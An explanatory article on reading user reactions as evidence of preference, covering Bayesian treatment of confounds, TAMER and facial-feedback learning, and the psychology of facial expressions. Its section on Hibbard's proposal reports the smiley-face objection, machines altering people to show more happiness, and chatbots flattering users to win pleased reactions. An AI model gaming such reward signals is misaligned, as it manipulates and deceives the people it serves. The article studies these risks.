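# Reading user reactions as evidence of preference: surprise, fatigue, social display and other confounds

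## What user reactions are and why systems read them

People smile, sigh, swear, say thank you or go quiet when they watch an AI system work, and since about 2000 researchers in machine learning and robotics have tried to infer from such reactions what people want. But one reaction can have many causes. For example, a household robot might usually carry laundry to the washing machine through the hallway. One day it goes through the kitchen, and its owner, who is sitting there, frowns. She may dislike the new route, or she may not mind it but be surprised to see the robot in the kitchen. She may also be concentrating on whether the basket will clear the table, tired and frowning at most things, or reading a message from her bank. The frown may look the same in all five cases, but only dislike of the route gives the robot a reason to go back to the hallway.

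### Basic terms

A *reaction* is anything a person shows or does in response to a system's behaviour without being asked to rate it. Showing nothing also counts as a reaction, though it is hard to interpret, as when the owner keeps reading while the robot rolls past. *Implicit feedback* is information about the system's performance that a person or a program infers from reactions. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement someone gives on purpose, such as a rating, a button press or a stated choice.

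Implicit feedback can come from actions as well as facial expressions. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale University, gives the example of a person putting aside an object that a robot has just handed over, which suggests that it was the wrong object at that moment. She is less sure how to classify speech. "Good job, robot" is explicit feedback by its wording, but a sarcastic tone can reverse its meaning. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that some researchers use the term differently, to mean whatever a trainer implies by withholding explicit feedback.

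A *policy* is the rule an AI system uses to choose what to do in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, a policy π(s, a) gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s. A person's *preference* is the behaviour or outcome they would rather have. Researchers often write it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and then look for the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot's owner might value a trip down the hallway at +1 and a trip through the kitchen at −1. Her frown is at best a clue to these numbers, which she has never written down.

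*Affect* is feeling in the broad sense, including moods and emotions, and *valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Valence does not always match preference. The tired owner and the owner with the message from her bank both feel something unpleasant, but neither feeling has anything to do with the route. Tiredness is a *confound* here, meaning a cause other than preference that changes the reaction and can be mistaken for preference by an observer.

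### The appeal of reactions

A button press is clearer than a frown, but people stop pressing buttons, which is one reason for designers to read facial reactions as well. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, cite several studies in which trainers gave a lot of feedback early on and very little afterwards. Candon found a similar problem when people played a version of the video game Space Invaders next to a small humanoid robot. They could tell the robot how it was doing, but they were busy with the game and seldom did. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had in mind people with prosthetic limbs, for whom constantly correcting the device is demanding.

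People scowl at robot vacuums and scold automatic doors whether or not anything is learning from them, so a system that used these reactions would place no extra burden on the user, according to Cui and colleagues. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, imagined a home assistant that detects frustration in its user's voice and learns not to repeat whatever caused it. However, Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to carry less information than explicit feedback over the same period, and perhaps to be harder to interpret.

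Reactions are therefore useful mainly because there are so many of them, but more data reduces only the errors that average out. If tiredness causes all of the owner's evening frowns, a system can learn no more about what the owner thinks of the route from a thousand of them than from ten.

### From behaviour to label

A *reaction model* uses a person's reactions to estimate what they think of the system's behaviour. Seven links connect the robot's detour to a label such as "disliked", and each can fail.

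1. The system acts, often several times within a few seconds, and the model may match a late or anticipatory reaction with the wrong action.
2. The person notices what the system did, unless something else has her attention, as with a player in Candon's study whose upset look came from losing a life in the game.
3. She compares the event with what she expected and what she wished, and an event can break her expectations while suiting her wishes perfectly well.
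4. She feels something, though the feeling may have begun before the robot moved.
5. She shows some of what she feels, and the sign can come out wrong: Jaques and colleagues cite a finding that people tend to smile when they are frustrated.
6. A sensor records her face or voice but can miss small signals, such as facial movements that last less than half a second.
7. A model attaches a label, which may be wrong if she differs from the people whose reactions the model learned from.

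A reaction model has to work back along this chain, from the recording to the person's opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven links held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain would then hold about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). A perfect sensor would raise that only to 53 per cent, because it would fix only one link. Real errors are neither equally likely nor independent, but the same reasoning explains how a very good face detector can still leave a poor estimate of preference.

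### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley-face objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early and ambitious proposal to learn from reactions. He distrusted laws for robots, such as Isaac Asimov's, because laws are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines emotions instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number. If a machine maximised average happiness, he wrote, its behaviour might be reinforced when unhappy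 people died.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would be fatal. He argued on a mailing list in May 2003 that huge numbers of tiny mannequins would meet such a machine's goal as well as happy people would. Hibbard (2003) replied that this described a crude stimulus-response loop, and that an intelligent mind would learn that human happiness is associated with family, food, freedom and friends. He compared this learning to a baby's love for its mother, which starts from warmth and milk and grows into something richer.

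The objection became famous in the form Yudkowsky (2007) gave it in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted Hibbard's proposal and asked of a superintelligence built that way, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) had already responded to a draft of the chapter. He complained that the scenario needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He also pointed to a revision he had published in 2004, in which the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like and people's agreement would correct it.

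Yudkowsky (2006) saw no relevant difference in the revision. He argued that a weak system cannot make molecular smileys, so none appear during training for anyone to label "not a smile". By the time the system can make them, its designers' frowns count for little against the vast number of smileys. People who call this outcome stupid are judging it by what the designers meant, but the machine acts only on what the training produced.

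Hibbard had a point that software can learn to tell a drawing from a face, but accurate recognition does not solve the whole problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) conceded the more important point, that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter people so that they express more happiness. Even a perfect recogniser would accept the resulting smiles, because they would be real. He proposed having a model of people as they are now judge the possible futures, so that a machine gains nothing by changing what people will later value.

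The story still circulates in Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which repeats the complaint that counting smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. It accepts, however, that badly specified measures are a real problem, because systems do find ways to raise a score without achieving what the designer intended. Even a system without superintelligence can do this. For example, a chatbot rewarded for pleased reactions can get them by flattering users.

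In Hibbard's original design, the signs of happiness are themselves the reward. Cui and colleagues instead assume that the person has a hidden reward function, and they treat her reactions as observations whose probability depends on that function and on what the system did. A system built this way can discount a smile that has some other cause, but it is still open to manipulation if its model ignores the ways the system itself can produce smiles.

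### TAMER and training by button press

The next step was far more modest, and it worked. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A trainer watches a software agent and signals approval or disapproval by pressing a button or saying "yes" or "no". In one experiment, trainers taught the agent to play Tetris. The instructions for trainers from outside computer science allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real session.

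The agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback. Write H(s, a) for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in situation s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's estimate of it. When the agent receives feedback h, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts its estimate to reduce the error. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Ĥ need not match H in size as long as it ranks the actions in the same order. The agent does not add up rewards far into the future, because an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects before giving feedback. In both tasks Knox and Stone tried, agents with human trainers reached a good policy faster than agents that learned on their own.

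TAMER makes no update when the trainer does nothing, because silence is ambiguous even when the trainer has a button for feedback. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the agent was already good enough. Button presses are explicit feedback, so TAMER skips most of the steps needed to infer a label from behaviour.

### From buttons to faces

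Other researchers replaced the button with facial expressions or used both. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor for preschool children, built by Goren Gordon's group, that used software to estimate each child's valence and engagement from the face and combined them into a reward. Veeriah and colleagues had the agent learn how to value a user's expressions. Their simulated gripper had to choose the grip that the user wanted for each object. The user could press a button that delivered a reward of −5 and sent the gripper back to the start, while a camera tracked 23 points around the eyebrows and mouth. The agent learned from the presses which expressions tended to come before punishment. It eventually tried one grip after another until the user's expression indicated approval.

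In the hardest version, with a new object in each of 15 rounds, the user pressed the button about 137 times on average with the camera-equipped agent and 624 times with an agent that had no camera. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because the agent without the camera identified objects only by number and so could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. When there were just two grips to choose from, it did better than the agent with the camera. All the data came from one well-trained user, whom the experimenters had told to be as expressive as possible.

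Jaques and colleagues used webcams to record the faces of 28 strangers looking at 334 machine-made sketches. They then trained the drawing model to produce sketches predicted to bring more amusement and contentment and less sadness and concentration. In a blind comparison, 79 other users chose between sketches made before and after this training, and the new ones won by 2,843 votes to 1,770, or about 62 per cent. So the expressions did contain information about taste, but single smiles were much less reliable. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own image on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Expressions also drifted over the session, so the same face could mean something different early and late.

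Li and colleagues took TAMER to a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would help train the agent, but used only their key presses because reading faces live in that setting was too difficult. Visitors who believed their expressions counted tended to exaggerate them, and those expressions matched their key presses better. This is encouraging for teaching agents through facial expressions, but a smile meant to instruct a machine is close to explicit feedback, so its accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of a spontaneous smile. Cui and colleagues later recorded people who had not been asked to teach or react.

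Robotics researchers such as Candon, whose current project is a robot that helps a person make pizza, combine what people do around the robot with presses of a "good job" or "bad job" button. People react to voice assistants and chatbots mostly through tone and wording, such as a sigh, a thank-you or a repeated request, and chatbot logs contain many such reactions.

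## Stating the inference from a reaction to a preference

The owner has frowned, and a reaction model must now estimate how probable it is that she dislikes the kitchen route. Bayes' rule works this out from two things: how probable dislike was before the frown, which statisticians call the *prior*, and how often she frowns at things she dislikes and at things she likes. In symbols,

P(dislike | frown) = P(frown | dislike) × P(dislike) ÷ P(frown)

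The bar means "given". P(frown) is the total probability of a frown across both cases, dislike and like: P(frown | dislike) × P(dislike) + P(frown | like) × P(like). To keep the example simple, "like" includes not minding.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the owner dislikes one in five of the changes the robot makes to its routine, so the prior is 20 per cent. She frowns at 40 per cent of the changes she dislikes and 10 per cent of those she likes. Out of 100 changes, she frowns at 8 of the 20 she dislikes and 8 of the 80 she likes. Half of her frowns are therefore at changes she dislikes, so a single frown raises the probability that she dislikes a change from 20 to 50 per cent.

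The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a reaction is if the person dislikes the behaviour than if she likes it. Here it is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds of dislike by this ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 4 becomes 4 to 4, or even. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 makes dislike less probable.

### Adding the hidden causes

The owner's frown rates depend on the circumstances. If she did not expect the robot in the kitchen, she will frown more often whatever she thinks of the route. Say she frowns at 50 per cent of unexpected changes that she dislikes and 30 per cent of those she likes. If she frowns, the probability that she dislikes the change is now only 29 per cent.

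Silence works in the same way. If an owner frowns at 40 per cent of the changes she dislikes and 10 per cent of those she likes, she shows nothing at 60 per cent and 90 per cent of them respectively, and her silence lowers the probability that she dislikes a change to 14 per cent. Tiredness makes some people frown at everything, but suppose it makes this owner frown less often, so that she shows nothing at 90 per cent of the changes she dislikes and 95 per cent of those she likes. The probability of dislike given her silence is then 19 per cent, which is almost the prior.

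| Reaction and circumstance | Probability if she dislikes it | Probability if she likes it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of dislike afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frown, change expected | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Frown, change unexpected | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 29% |
| Silence, alert | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 14% |
| Silence, tired | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19% |

A model seldom knows which row applies. If there is an even chance that the change surprised her, it should average the frown probabilities, which gives 0.45 under dislike and 0.2 under liking, and then apply Bayes' rule. The answer is 36 per cent. In general, with c standing for the hidden circumstance,

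P(frown | preference) = Σ P(frown | preference, c) × P(c), summed over every c.

Expectation, tiredness, audience and attention are all such circumstances. With guests at the table, the owner may smile at anything the robot does, so her smile has a ratio near 1. If she never noticed the robot, the ratio is exactly 1, however fierce her expression. The formula also assumes that each circumstance is equally common whether or not she likes the route, which can be false. For example, tiredness may make the owner want the robot out of her kitchen, changing her preference as well as her expression.

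People seem to make similar allowances when they read each other. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* describes a gambling experiment in which participants judged how a player would feel after a bet. Their judgements depended on both the amount won and how it compared with the bet's expected value. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how observers predict the emotions of people facing a public dilemma with high stakes. To explain the observers' predictions, the model had to include the players' concern for fairness and reputation as well as their preferences about money. Both results concern what observers think someone feels, and observers can be wrong.

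### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues named the general version of this problem Learning from Implicit Human Feedback and defined it by eight items, ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩. Five come from ordinary reinforcement learning: the possible situations S, the actions A, the probabilities T of moving from one situation to the next, the probabilities d₀ of starting in each situation, and the discount factor γ. The other three involve the person, H. Rᴴ is her hidden reward function. Xᴴ is the set of observations that may contain her reactions, such as stretches of video. The observation function Ξ gives the probability of each observation x, given her reward function and what the system has done.

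The system has to maximise the person's total discounted reward under Rᴴ, but all it receives is x. Bayes' rule applies as before, with whole reward functions in place of "like" and "dislike". If ξ is the sequence of situations and actions so far, then

P(R | x, ξ) ∝ Ξ(x | ξ, R) × P(R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The invented frown rates above are a very small example of Ξ.

Confounds enter through S, which Cui and colleagues define to include every human or environmental factor that affects the reaction, so the owner's tiredness and her guests belong to the situation as much as the robot's position does. Her reactions may also shift as she forms a new idea of the task or of the robot's policy, while her reward function stays constant. This formulation allows for all the hidden causes, but someone still has to model them. In Cui and colleagues' own experiment, the observers kept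 their attention on the agent, and the researchers did not model changes in what the observers expected.

A person can also react to something that did not happen. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. A system that accounted for this belief could attribute their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré therefore score an event by adding up how much the person values each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present.

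In their model, such reactions do not always determine the values. Suppose the owner believes that every trip through the kitchen scratches her table. Her reactions then reveal only the combined value of the route and the scratch. A total of −1 could come entirely from either one, and no number of further trips would separate them until she could see that one had left the table untouched. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can actually occur can be produced by adding and scaling the combinations she believes occur.

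### How silence depends on habit

Silence can be strong evidence of disapproval. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats with rewards and punishments. Of 227 participants, 125 usually rewarded correct moves and usually didn't respond to wrong ones. Another 93 usually responded to both, 6 responded mainly to mistakes, and 3 rarely responded at all.

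Loftin and colleagues model a trainer's feedback using the probability ε that she misjudges a move, and the probabilities μ⁺ and μ⁻ that she stays silent after a move she considers right or wrong. The probability of silence is (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct move and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one. Suppose a trainer always rewards moves she thinks are right, never punishes, and misjudges one move in ten. She is silent after 10 per cent of correct moves and 90 per cent of wrong ones, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the move being wrong.

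A version of the algorithm that estimated each trainer's habits learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a version that assumed trainers usually respond to both right and wrong moves. But the first version could learn those habits only because trainers also gave explicit feedback, which showed it the right move in some situations.

It is similarly hard to tell whether a chatbot user liked an answer she didn't copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is also inclined to act. Suppose she likes 80 per cent of answers, both factual and conversational. If she copies 90 per cent of the factual answers she likes, there is only a 29 per cent chance that she liked one she didn't copy. If she copies 10 per cent of the conversational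 replies she likes, the chance that she liked an uncopied one is 78 per cent, close to the original 80.

Wang and colleagues estimate both the liking and the inclination to act, and they prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. To test the method, they hid some of the positive ratings in three datasets of explicit ratings. On one dataset, the model explained 79 per cent of the variation in the ratings, up from 55 per cent when missing feedback counted as dislike. Real silence may be harder to interpret, because the copying rate alone gives only the product of the two quantities. A rate of 8 per cent fits a user who likes 80 per cent of answers and copies a tenth of those, but also one who likes 10 per cent and copies four-fifths of those.

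### Why more frowns may not help

The frown rate has the same weakness. Medical researchers meet it when they estimate how common an illness is from imperfect diagnoses. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, which deals with schizophrenia in administrative databases, writes the observed rate as the sum of true and false positives. For frowns, let d be the share of changes the owner dislikes, s her frown rate for those, and q her frown rate for the rest. The observed rate f is then

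f = d × s + (1 − d) × q, which gives d = (f − q) ÷ (s − q).

If she frowns at 16 per cent of changes, and s and q are 40 and 10 per cent as before, she dislikes 20 per cent of them. But she may just concentrate hard in the kitchen and frown 16 per cent of the time whatever the robot does. Then s and q are equal, the formula divides by zero, and d could be anything. Going from 100 observations to 10,000 shrinks the margin of error on the frown rate from about 7 percentage points to 0.7, but it doesn't help tell the two explanations apart, because both predict a rate of 16 per cent.

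Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, warn that many published medical rates are biased because nobody has corrected them for the test's errors. A laboratory can measure those errors by testing patients whose condition it already knows. Measuring the errors in reading frowns as evidence of preference would similarly require a set of events about which the owner's opinion is already known.

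Repetition can weaken the case for dislike. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner is having a bad day, on which she frowns at 80 per cent of what the robot does, whether or not she likes it. On other days the original rates hold. One frown at the kitchen route then raises the probability of dislike to about 30 per cent. Ten frowns on ten trips that day bring it back to 20 per cent, because ten in a row would be very unlikely on a normal day even if she disliked the route. A model that treated the ten frowns as independent evidence would multiply the odds of dislike by 4¹⁰, roughly a million, and become almost certain that she disliked it.

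### The preferences of irrational agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a far more general result. In their setup, an observer already knows a person's whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns the person's wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) = π. They showed that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, since one can always pick a planner that ignores R and produces π.

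Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about actions, but their argument also applies to facial expressions if a rule linking opinions to expressions replaces the planner. The rule "frown at the robot in the kitchen, whatever you think of it" is consistent with every opinion the owner could have of the robot.

That rule looks contrived, but preferring simpler explanations does little to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that absurd pairs score very well. One describes a person who wants nothing and follows π by rote. Another describes a person whose only wish is to do exactly what π prescribes. Reversing both halves of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to the program's length. "She dislikes the kitchen route and frowns at what she dislikes" and "she loves it and frowns at what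 she loves" predict the same frowns.

These results hold for any reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation a human judge would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones, since human biases are complex and cultures disagree about what is rational. This step is weaker, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest one that reproduces the behaviour, but the reversed explanation is a problem whether or not the step holds.

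The theorem therefore rules out inference without assumptions, but people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they could not have learned from observation. One such assumption is that people frown more at what they dislike than at what they like, which rules out the reversed explanation.

Economists and machine-learning researchers routinely use such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone are not enough to identify a person's rewards, beliefs about consequences and discounting of the future all at once. Researchers have a much better chance of recovering the beliefs if they can take the rewards as known. But an assumption that suits one kind of person may not suit another. Psychologists think most people's discounting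 does not follow the usual exponential formula. Skalse and Abate (2024) found, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, that the behaviour of such people generally leaves their rewards too uncertain to identify the best policy.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but this was not enough, because someone maximising R still looks the same as someone minimising −R. They then added either the assumption that the person is close to optimal or a set of tasks in which the person's rewards are known. In simulations, learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that stood in for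 the planner was inaccurate enough to cancel the gain, and an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better.

Irrationality can make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that in some tasks a perfectly rational agent acts the same way whatever its rewards are, while the actions of a certain kind of irrational agent reveal its rewards completely. By the same logic, an owner who groans at every small delay may be easier to read than a stoical one, provided the model represents her habits correctly.

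### Breaking the tie

The most direct way to separate two causes is to vary one and hold the other fixed. The robot could choose between the hallway and the kitchen by a virtual coin toss and announce its choice in advance on a random half of the trips. Because the owner's tiredness cannot influence the coin toss, tired evenings will fall about equally on both routes. With the invented figures from the table, an owner who does not mind the kitchen frowns at 10 per cent of announced kitchen trips and 30 per cent of unannounced ones. An owner who dislikes it frowns at 40 and 50 per cent respectively. Fifty announced kitchen trips would therefore produce around 5 frowns from the first owner and 20 from the second, a difference that 10,000 uncontrolled observations might never reveal.

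A robot cannot control whether its owner has guests or sleeps badly, but it can record who is in the room, what time it is and where she is looking. In the worked example, learning whether the change surprised her moves the estimate from 36 per cent to either 50 or 29. The timing of the recording also matters. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that participants could infer what someone wanted from her emotional reactions. When she had watched the outcome without causing it, how well they could infer her beliefs depended on whether they saw only her reaction to the actual outcome or also her reaction to the expected one. A camera that starts only when the robot enters the kitchen would miss her earlier reaction to the expected outcome.

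Armstrong and Mindermann give a case in which one more measurement could distinguish between two opposite motives. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a real Alice, the observer could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, though interpreting that also relies on assumptions about people.

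The robot can also ask the owner whether she dislikes the kitchen route, since an experiment can show that the route causes her frowns but not that they express dislike. If she answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, whatever her opinion, then "I don't like it" has a likelihood ratio of 19. After the frown of surprise, this answer raises the probability of dislike from 29 to 89 per cent. It would take about six more such frowns, each independent of the others, to do the same. Her answer is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and the robot has to assume that she usually means what she says.

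## Checking how closely faces follow feelings

The owner's frown rates of 40 and 10 per cent are invented, but psychologists have been measuring real rates in laboratories since the 1920s. They have mostly studied emotions rather than opinions about a machine, so their results apply to one step between the robot's detour and the label, the step from what a person feels to what her face shows.

### Measuring a facial movement

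Much of this research relies on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial behaviour into *action units*, each the movement of one or more muscles. Lowering the brows is action unit 4, raising the cheeks is 6 and pulling up the corners of the mouth is 12. A trained coder who sees the robot's owner frown records action unit 4 without judging whether she is annoyed.

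Researchers can then compare faces using the action units they share. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) use a match score. This is twice the number of action units that two faces share, divided by the total number across both. If one face has lowered brows and tightened eyelids, and another has both of these plus widened eyes and pressed lips, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or about 0.67.

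Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle activity too slight to see. This method, electromyography, often targets the corrugator muscle, which draws the brows together, and the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth. However, it is worse than visual observation at separating one movement from another.

A household robot would have to use a camera and software. Some programs list action units. Others go straight from the image to a word such as "angry", so it is hard to know whether an error came from the measurement or the interpretation. Programs that list action units can also fail. Le Mau and colleagues had three experts code 604 photographs by hand because automatic coding systematically got certain action units wrong.

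### Reliable and specific expressions

An expression is *reliable* if people usually show it when they have the emotion, and *specific* if they seldom show it at other times. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, argue that an expression needs both properties to be used to diagnose an emotion. Le Mau and colleagues call reliability strong if the expression appears in at least 70 per cent of cases, moderate from 40 to 69 per cent, and weak from 20 to 39 per cent. By that scale, the owner's invented frown is only just moderately reliable.

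The likelihood ratio depends on both properties, so an unreliable expression can still be good evidence. If someone wrinkles her nose at 13 per cent of the things that disgust her and 1 per cent of everything else, wrinkling it gives a ratio of 13 in favour of disgust. A smile that appears on 90 per cent of happy occasions and 90 per cent of unhappy ones is very reliable but has a ratio of 1.

### The meta-analyses and the reply

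Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, an emotion occurred with its full predicted expression in about 13% of cases, and with a full or partial one in about 23%. The average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

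For a single observation, the low co-occurrence matters most when the face shows nothing. Suppose something has a 20 per cent chance of disgusting a person, and she shows at least part of the expression 23 per cent of the time when disgusted and 5 per cent of the time when not. Seeing no sign of disgust lowers the probability that she is disgusted only from 20 to 17 per cent, while seeing the expression raises it to 53 per cent. But if she makes that face 20 per cent of the time when not disgusted, seeing it raises the probability to just 22 per cent. The two co-occurrence figures do not measure how often people make the face without the emotion, so we cannot tell from them which of these cases is realistic.

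A correlation of .30 means that differences in the intensity of feeling account for 9 per cent of the variation in the intensity of expression. If both follow a normal distribution, a person whose expression is stronger than average also has a stronger feeling than average about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A company comparing two designs across thousands of users might find a correlation of this size useful, as long as confounds affect both groups equally, but a robot that has seen one frown has little evidence of how strongly the person feels.

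Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the association is up to 50 per cent larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies that followed the same person through several events out of their main analyses, and excluded studies of amusement from the analysis of happiness. Witkower and colleagues expect a more comprehensive set of studies would have produced even larger effects.

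The two sides disagree partly about what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues compare the link between faces and emotions with other findings in psychology, and by that standard it is large. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether the predicted face usually accompanies the emotion, and it does not. Both can be right, but someone interpreting one user's face needs the second standard. The objection about excluded studies is a bigger problem for a pessimist, because a system that watches the same owner for months closely resembles the studies that followed one person through several events.

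### Amusement and the other emotions

Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, had already reviewed many of those studies. They consider the correlation within one person the most informative measure, which shows whether she smiles more at the jokes she finds funnier. Comparisons between people are also affected by how much each person tends to smile.

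| Emotion | People who showed the expected movements | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% smiled at single jokes, 90% at an unexpected amusing event | .56 to .73 |
| Other positive emotions | No figures | About .30 for pictures, .19 for imagined scenes |
| Surprise | 0 to 8% showed the full expression, and usually a minority showed any part of it | .46 in one study |
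| Disgust | 36% wrinkled their noses at a scene in a horror film | .20 to .35 for pictures and real objects |
| Sadness | No figures | .24 for imagined scenes, .74 for a film |
| Anger | 4% of children, when another child cheated in a game | .19 for imagined scenes |
| Fear | 18% showed some part of the expression during a frightening film | .06 to .11 for imagined scenes |

Amusement stands out, with a correlation of .65. By the same calculation as before, that means a 73 per cent chance that a stronger smile than usual goes with more amusement than usual. The high figure for sadness is doubtful, because the film showed a woman crying and viewers may have copied her face. Disgust looks weak here but did best in the later meta-analyses, probably in part because Durán and Fernández-Dols left amusement out of their main analysis of happiness.

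Surprised faces were rare even after dramatic events. In one experiment, participants opened the laboratory door and found themselves in a strange new room. Only 21 to 33 per cent showed any given part of the surprise expression, such as raised eyebrows or widened eyes.

In Ekman's theory, each basic emotion triggers its own facial programme, and an expression can be missing because the feeling was too weak or because the person suppressed it. Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that either explains most cases. Amusement does not have to be intense to show, since people smile at moderately funny jokes. Electrodes should catch faint expressions, but they generally gave lower correlations between feeling and face than visible movements did. Feeling and face matched more closely when amusement was more intense, but not when surprise was. They doubt suppression because most emotions other than amusement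 matched their expressions poorly even when people were alone. Company made no difference to expressions of surprise and usually made people smile more at jokes.

They suggest that the theory may need an extra condition, a "factor X", that has to be present before a feeling shows on the face. For surprise, they found evidence against several candidates, including how new the event is, how long it lasts and whether it matters to the person's goals.

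Frowns have low specificity. Lowered brows were the most common part of the predicted expression in sadness, anger and fear, and also appeared in disgust and after some surprises. Reisenzein and colleagues mention an unpleasant feeling, a blocked goal and mental effort as possible common causes. A robot could manage without knowing whether its owner is sad or angry, as long as it could infer from her frown that something was unpleasant for her. Mental effort is harder to deal with because she may be frowning only in concentration, for example over a crossword.

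### Basic emotions and constructed emotions

Psychologists who hold the *basic-emotion* view think that certain emotions evolved with their own typical expressions. They claim that people scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough at other times, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl. They expect some variation around the typical pattern, and they explain larger departures by social rules, attempts to control the emotion or cultural "dialects".

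The view has changed since Ekman's early work. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they count gaze, voice, touch and movements of the head and body as signals too. On their account, studies of the face alone miss part of the signal. Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse behaviour outside the laboratory, and their *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020) supports the idea of shared patterns. But they linked expressions to situations, and two people in the same situation may feel differently.

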